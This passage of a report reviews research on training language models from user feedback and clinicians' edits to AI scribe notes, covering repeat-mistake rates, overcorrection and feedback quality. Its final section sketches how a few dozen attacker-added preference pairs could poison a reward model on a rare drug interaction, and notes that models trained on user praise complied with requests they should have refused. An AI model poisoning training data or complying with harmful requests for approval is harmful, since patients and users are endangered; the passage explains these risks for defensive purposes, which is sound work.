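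Only the last two rows isolate the effect of the complaints, since both sets of new answers came from the same, stronger model. Using the complaints improved results on short questions but worsened them on harder ones. Results on the harder questions also got worse with the other collection.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the harder questions contained clear instructions, and that a model trained to guess unstated wishes may follow instructions less closely. Don-Yehiya and colleagues illustrate how this could happen with a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan. A model trained on the revised answer could start giving vegan recipes to people who never asked for them. In the real conversations that Don-Yehiya and colleagues examined, a language model judged that only 47.9% of the feedback should apply to everyone who asks the same question.

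Don-Yehiya and colleagues think that earlier work underestimated the value of feedback because it relied on language models to judge the results. They looked at real conversations in which a revision fixed the user's problem only when the reviser had seen the feedback. The judge preferred the successful revision in 34% of cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one, often because it favoured changes of style.

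This is a serious problem for anyone who evaluates feedback automatically, but it may not explain the results of Liu and colleagues, because a language model also scored the short questions, where the complaints helped. And Don-Yehiya and colleagues revised answers without training a model. Their automatic check of whether a revision had solved a real user's problem also agreed poorly with human annotators (kappa 0.24).

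Self-distillation has produced better results with similar data. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) trained four models on users' follow-up messages from 14,000 WildChat conversations. They did not have to identify the complaints first, because an irrelevant message barely changes the model's probabilities and so has little effect on training. All four models then scored 0.9 to 8.2 points higher on a test of general answers and 0.2 to 1.3 points higher on a test of following instructions. Most of these gains were modest, but they came from messages that people had written for their own purposes.

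Simulated users can make such methods look better than they are. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) found usable feedback in 96.7% of tasks with simulated users but 54.0% of comparable tasks with real ones.

### Training on clinicians' edits

Clinicians edit the notes that AI scribes draft as part of their work. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) explains that developers can use user edits as supervision, preferences or rewards. With a scribe, the edited note can serve as the target output, or it can be paired with the draft as the preferred version. A reward could depend on how little the clinician had to change.

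Training a model on clinicians' edits is risky because clinicians know things the model does not. *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) examined notes from 30,000 consultations in which clinicians had used a commercial scribe. Several of the researchers work at Abridge, which makes the main scribe in the San Francisco study. The researchers estimate that over 45% of the edited notes contained at least one change that the model's input did not support. A doctor might add a test result that a colleague had mentioned by phone. The addition would be correct, but a model trained to produce it from the recording alone would learn to invent test results.

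The real edits are confidential, so the researchers simulated edits for their training experiment. Three small open models drafted summaries of hospital stays from a public database of patient records. GPT-5.5 then edited the drafts to match the summaries clinicians had written, and the researchers fine-tuned each model on the edited versions of its own drafts.

Training on all the edits made the summaries more like the clinicians' but less faithful to the records. For one model, Qwen, a measure of shared medical terms rose from 0.253 to 0.380, while a score for accuracy fell from 3.39 to 1.94 out of 5. A developer who compared the new summaries only with clinicians' notes would have considered the training a success.

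The researchers then had GPT-5.5 identify the unsupported edits, undid them and trained the models again. The models still covered more of what clinicians wrote, with little or no loss of accuracy. Nurse practitioners compared summaries for ten hospital stays. In eight cases, they found the untrained model's summary better supported by the records than the summary from the model trained on all edits. The model trained on filtered edits was at least as good as the untrained one in nine cases.

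Ten cases are few, and simulated edits may be more thorough than a busy doctor's. The filter also made mistakes. On one set of 150 edits, it agreed with clinicians 78% of the time about whether the records supported the change. Still, the experiment is a good reason to check every edit against the information available to the model. A scribe's maker can do this because it has the recording or transcript.

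### How often the mistake comes back

General test scores do not show whether a model has stopped making the mistakes that people reported. The most direct measure is the repeat-mistake rate:

Repeat-mistake rate = reported cases in which the model makes the same mistake again / reported cases tested

Suppose clinicians report 100 summaries that list a discontinued drug as current. After retraining, the model repeats the mistake in 20 of those cases, makes a different mistake in 10 and is right in 70. The repeat-mistake rate is 20% and the overall failure rate is 30%. A developer should report both.

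Software also needs a rule for deciding whether two mistakes are the same. *Explore with Memory, Learn without It* (2026) does this for programming tasks by comparing "error signatures", such as the failing input and the error message. It divides repeats by the number of wrong answers instead of the number of cases. In the example, this would give 20 out of 30, or 67%, so figures from different studies are not always comparable.

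Some mistakes disappear without any training. If a model made each of 100 mistakes in only 60% of runs, running it again would seem to repair about 40 of them. If a retrained model then made those mistakes in 20% of runs, that rate should be compared with 60%, not 100%. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) tested whether repairs lasted when an agent met the same task again. When the agent kept a lesson from its mistake, 76.9% of repairs held at the second encounter and 67.3% at the third, compared with 52.4% and 42.9% when it only retried.

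*MedicalRSI* (Wang, Palangi and colleagues, 2026) measured repeated mistakes during the training of an agent that works with electronic health records. For example, the agent checks a patient's latest magnesium level and orders a replacement dose if it is low. The failures came from automated tasks graded by software, not from practitioners' reports.

With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model repeated its mistake on 68% of the tasks it had previously failed. One reason is that when every attempt at a task fails, the model has no better attempt to learn from. Wang and colleagues therefore had the model read some of its failed attempts and write short instructions for that type of task. They then trained it on attempts made with and without the instructions. When they tested it without the instructions, it repeated the mistake on 42% of previously failed tasks.

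The difference suggests that training had stored some of the lessons in the model's weights. But the tasks came from the training set, so part of what the model learned may have been specific to those cases. The model could also avoid the old mistake and still get the task wrong.

On separate test tasks, the finished system succeeded 85.1% of the time with its written instructions and 65.0% without them, compared with 62.8% for ordinary reinforcement learning. Most of its advantage over ordinary reinforcement learning therefore came from the instructions, which a developer can change without retraining the model.

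### Side effects of training on a few corrections

A model trained repeatedly on the warfarin report could learn that this patient does not take warfarin without learning to check for stop orders. Wang and colleagues found a broader version of this problem. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised a small model's success from 45.8% to 72.3% on new patients who needed the types of task it had practised, but its success on unfamiliar types of task fell from 31.7% to 26.7%. The fall could be chance, since there were only 60 of those tests, but there was no sign that the new skill had transferred. A larger model improved on unfamiliar tasks, from 20.0% to 38.3%.

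Developers usually guard against memorisation by varying the training examples. A developer could turn the warfarin report into examples with different drugs, patients and ways of recording a stop order, and keep some of them out of training. If the model gets the reported case right but fails the unseen ones, it has probably memorised the case. Training for fewer passes can also help. Kara and Ersoy's model reached its best results after five or six passes through the 282 problems, and a seventh brought no further gain.

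The opposite problem is overcorrection, in which the model applies a lesson where it does not belong. The vegan recipe is a hypothetical example, but the lower scores on harder questions in the study by Liu and colleagues may be a real one. In the warfarin case, the training examples, like the regression tests, should therefore include patients who still take warfarin.

Training on a correction can also damage unrelated skills, because a model uses the same weights for many tasks. In the experiment by Kleine Buening and colleagues, the smallest model gained 8.2 points on general answers, but its score on difficult maths and coding questions fell from 9.0 to 7.8. The other three models' scores on that test did not fall.

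Developers commonly mix older training data with the corrections to preserve the model's other skills. They may also penalise the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. Meta did both in its experiment with hearts, training on ordinary helpfulness and safety tasks at the same time. Helpfulness still fell by 16% when hearts had the most weight, so developers who mix in other tasks also need to limit the new signal.

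Regression tests can catch the damage that remains. Wang and colleagues found that 29% of the instructions their model wrote in the first five rounds of training made it perform worse than it did with no instructions, and 16% did so in the last five. They therefore tested each new set and replaced the stored one only if the new set did clearly better. They also retested the stored instructions in every round, because advice that helped an earlier version of the model may not help a later one. For instance, once the agent has learned to ignore old magnesium results, a reminder to do so won't stop it from choosing the wrong dose. New weights also need to be tested before they replace the old ones, on a wider range of tests, because their effects are less predictable.

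### Mistaken and malicious feedback

Some feedback is wrong because the reporter made a mistake or wants to manipulate the model. Independent mistakes tend to cancel out across many reports, but shared misconceptions and coordinated attacks do not.

A small amount of bad data can matter if it concerns a rare subject. Suppose a developer trains a reward model on 100,000 preference pairs, of which 40 concern an unusual drug interaction. Clinicians chose the safe answer in all 40. An attacker then adds 60 pairs that favour a dangerous answer. The added pairs make up less than 0.1% of the data but 60% of the pairs on that interaction, so the reward model could learn to prefer the dangerous answer. Related examples about other drugs might prevent this, but the total size of the dataset gives little protection.

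Honest feedback can do harm in larger amounts. The models' accuracy rose steadily as Jeong and colleagues removed more of the unsupported edits, so the experiment gives no reason to think that a moderate number of such edits is harmless.

Praise can also be misleading. Liu and colleagues found that some users praised chatbots for complying with requests they should have refused. Meta's reward model also tended to penalise justified refusals. Filtering the training data helped only slightly, so Han and colleagues kept the problematic examples and relied on the separate safety reward. Safety scores still fell in both versions trained on hearts.

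Checks on reporters can reduce some of these risks. Verifying a reporter's medical licence or hospital account makes it harder to create fake reporters. Limiting how many reports from one person enter training keeps any individual from dominating the data. Developers can also test reporters on cases with known answers. If reporters must judge at least 15 of 20 such cases correctly, someone who is right 90% of the time has about a 99% chance of passing, while someone who clicks at random has about a 2% chance.

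These checks won't catch an attacker who answers honestly except on one subject, or a good doctor who is wrong about one drug. The developer also has to check the report itself, against the patient's record or with a second clinician. Experts sometimes disagree for good reasons, so if the second clinician disagrees, the developer should look more closely at the report rather than reject it automatically. For a correction that would affect many patients, it makes sense to wait for confirmation from another hospital.

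Using a language model to screen reports is cheaper, but the model is less accurate at recognizing a correct fix when it could not have fixed the error itself. Don-Yehiya and colleagues asked a model to choose between a revision that fixed an error and one that did not. It chose correctly 87.7% of the time when it had been able to fix the error without help, but only 72.2% of the time when it had needed the feedback. An automatic screen may therefore reject more of the reports that could teach the model something new. A developer that uses one should have clinicians review a random sample of the rejected reports.
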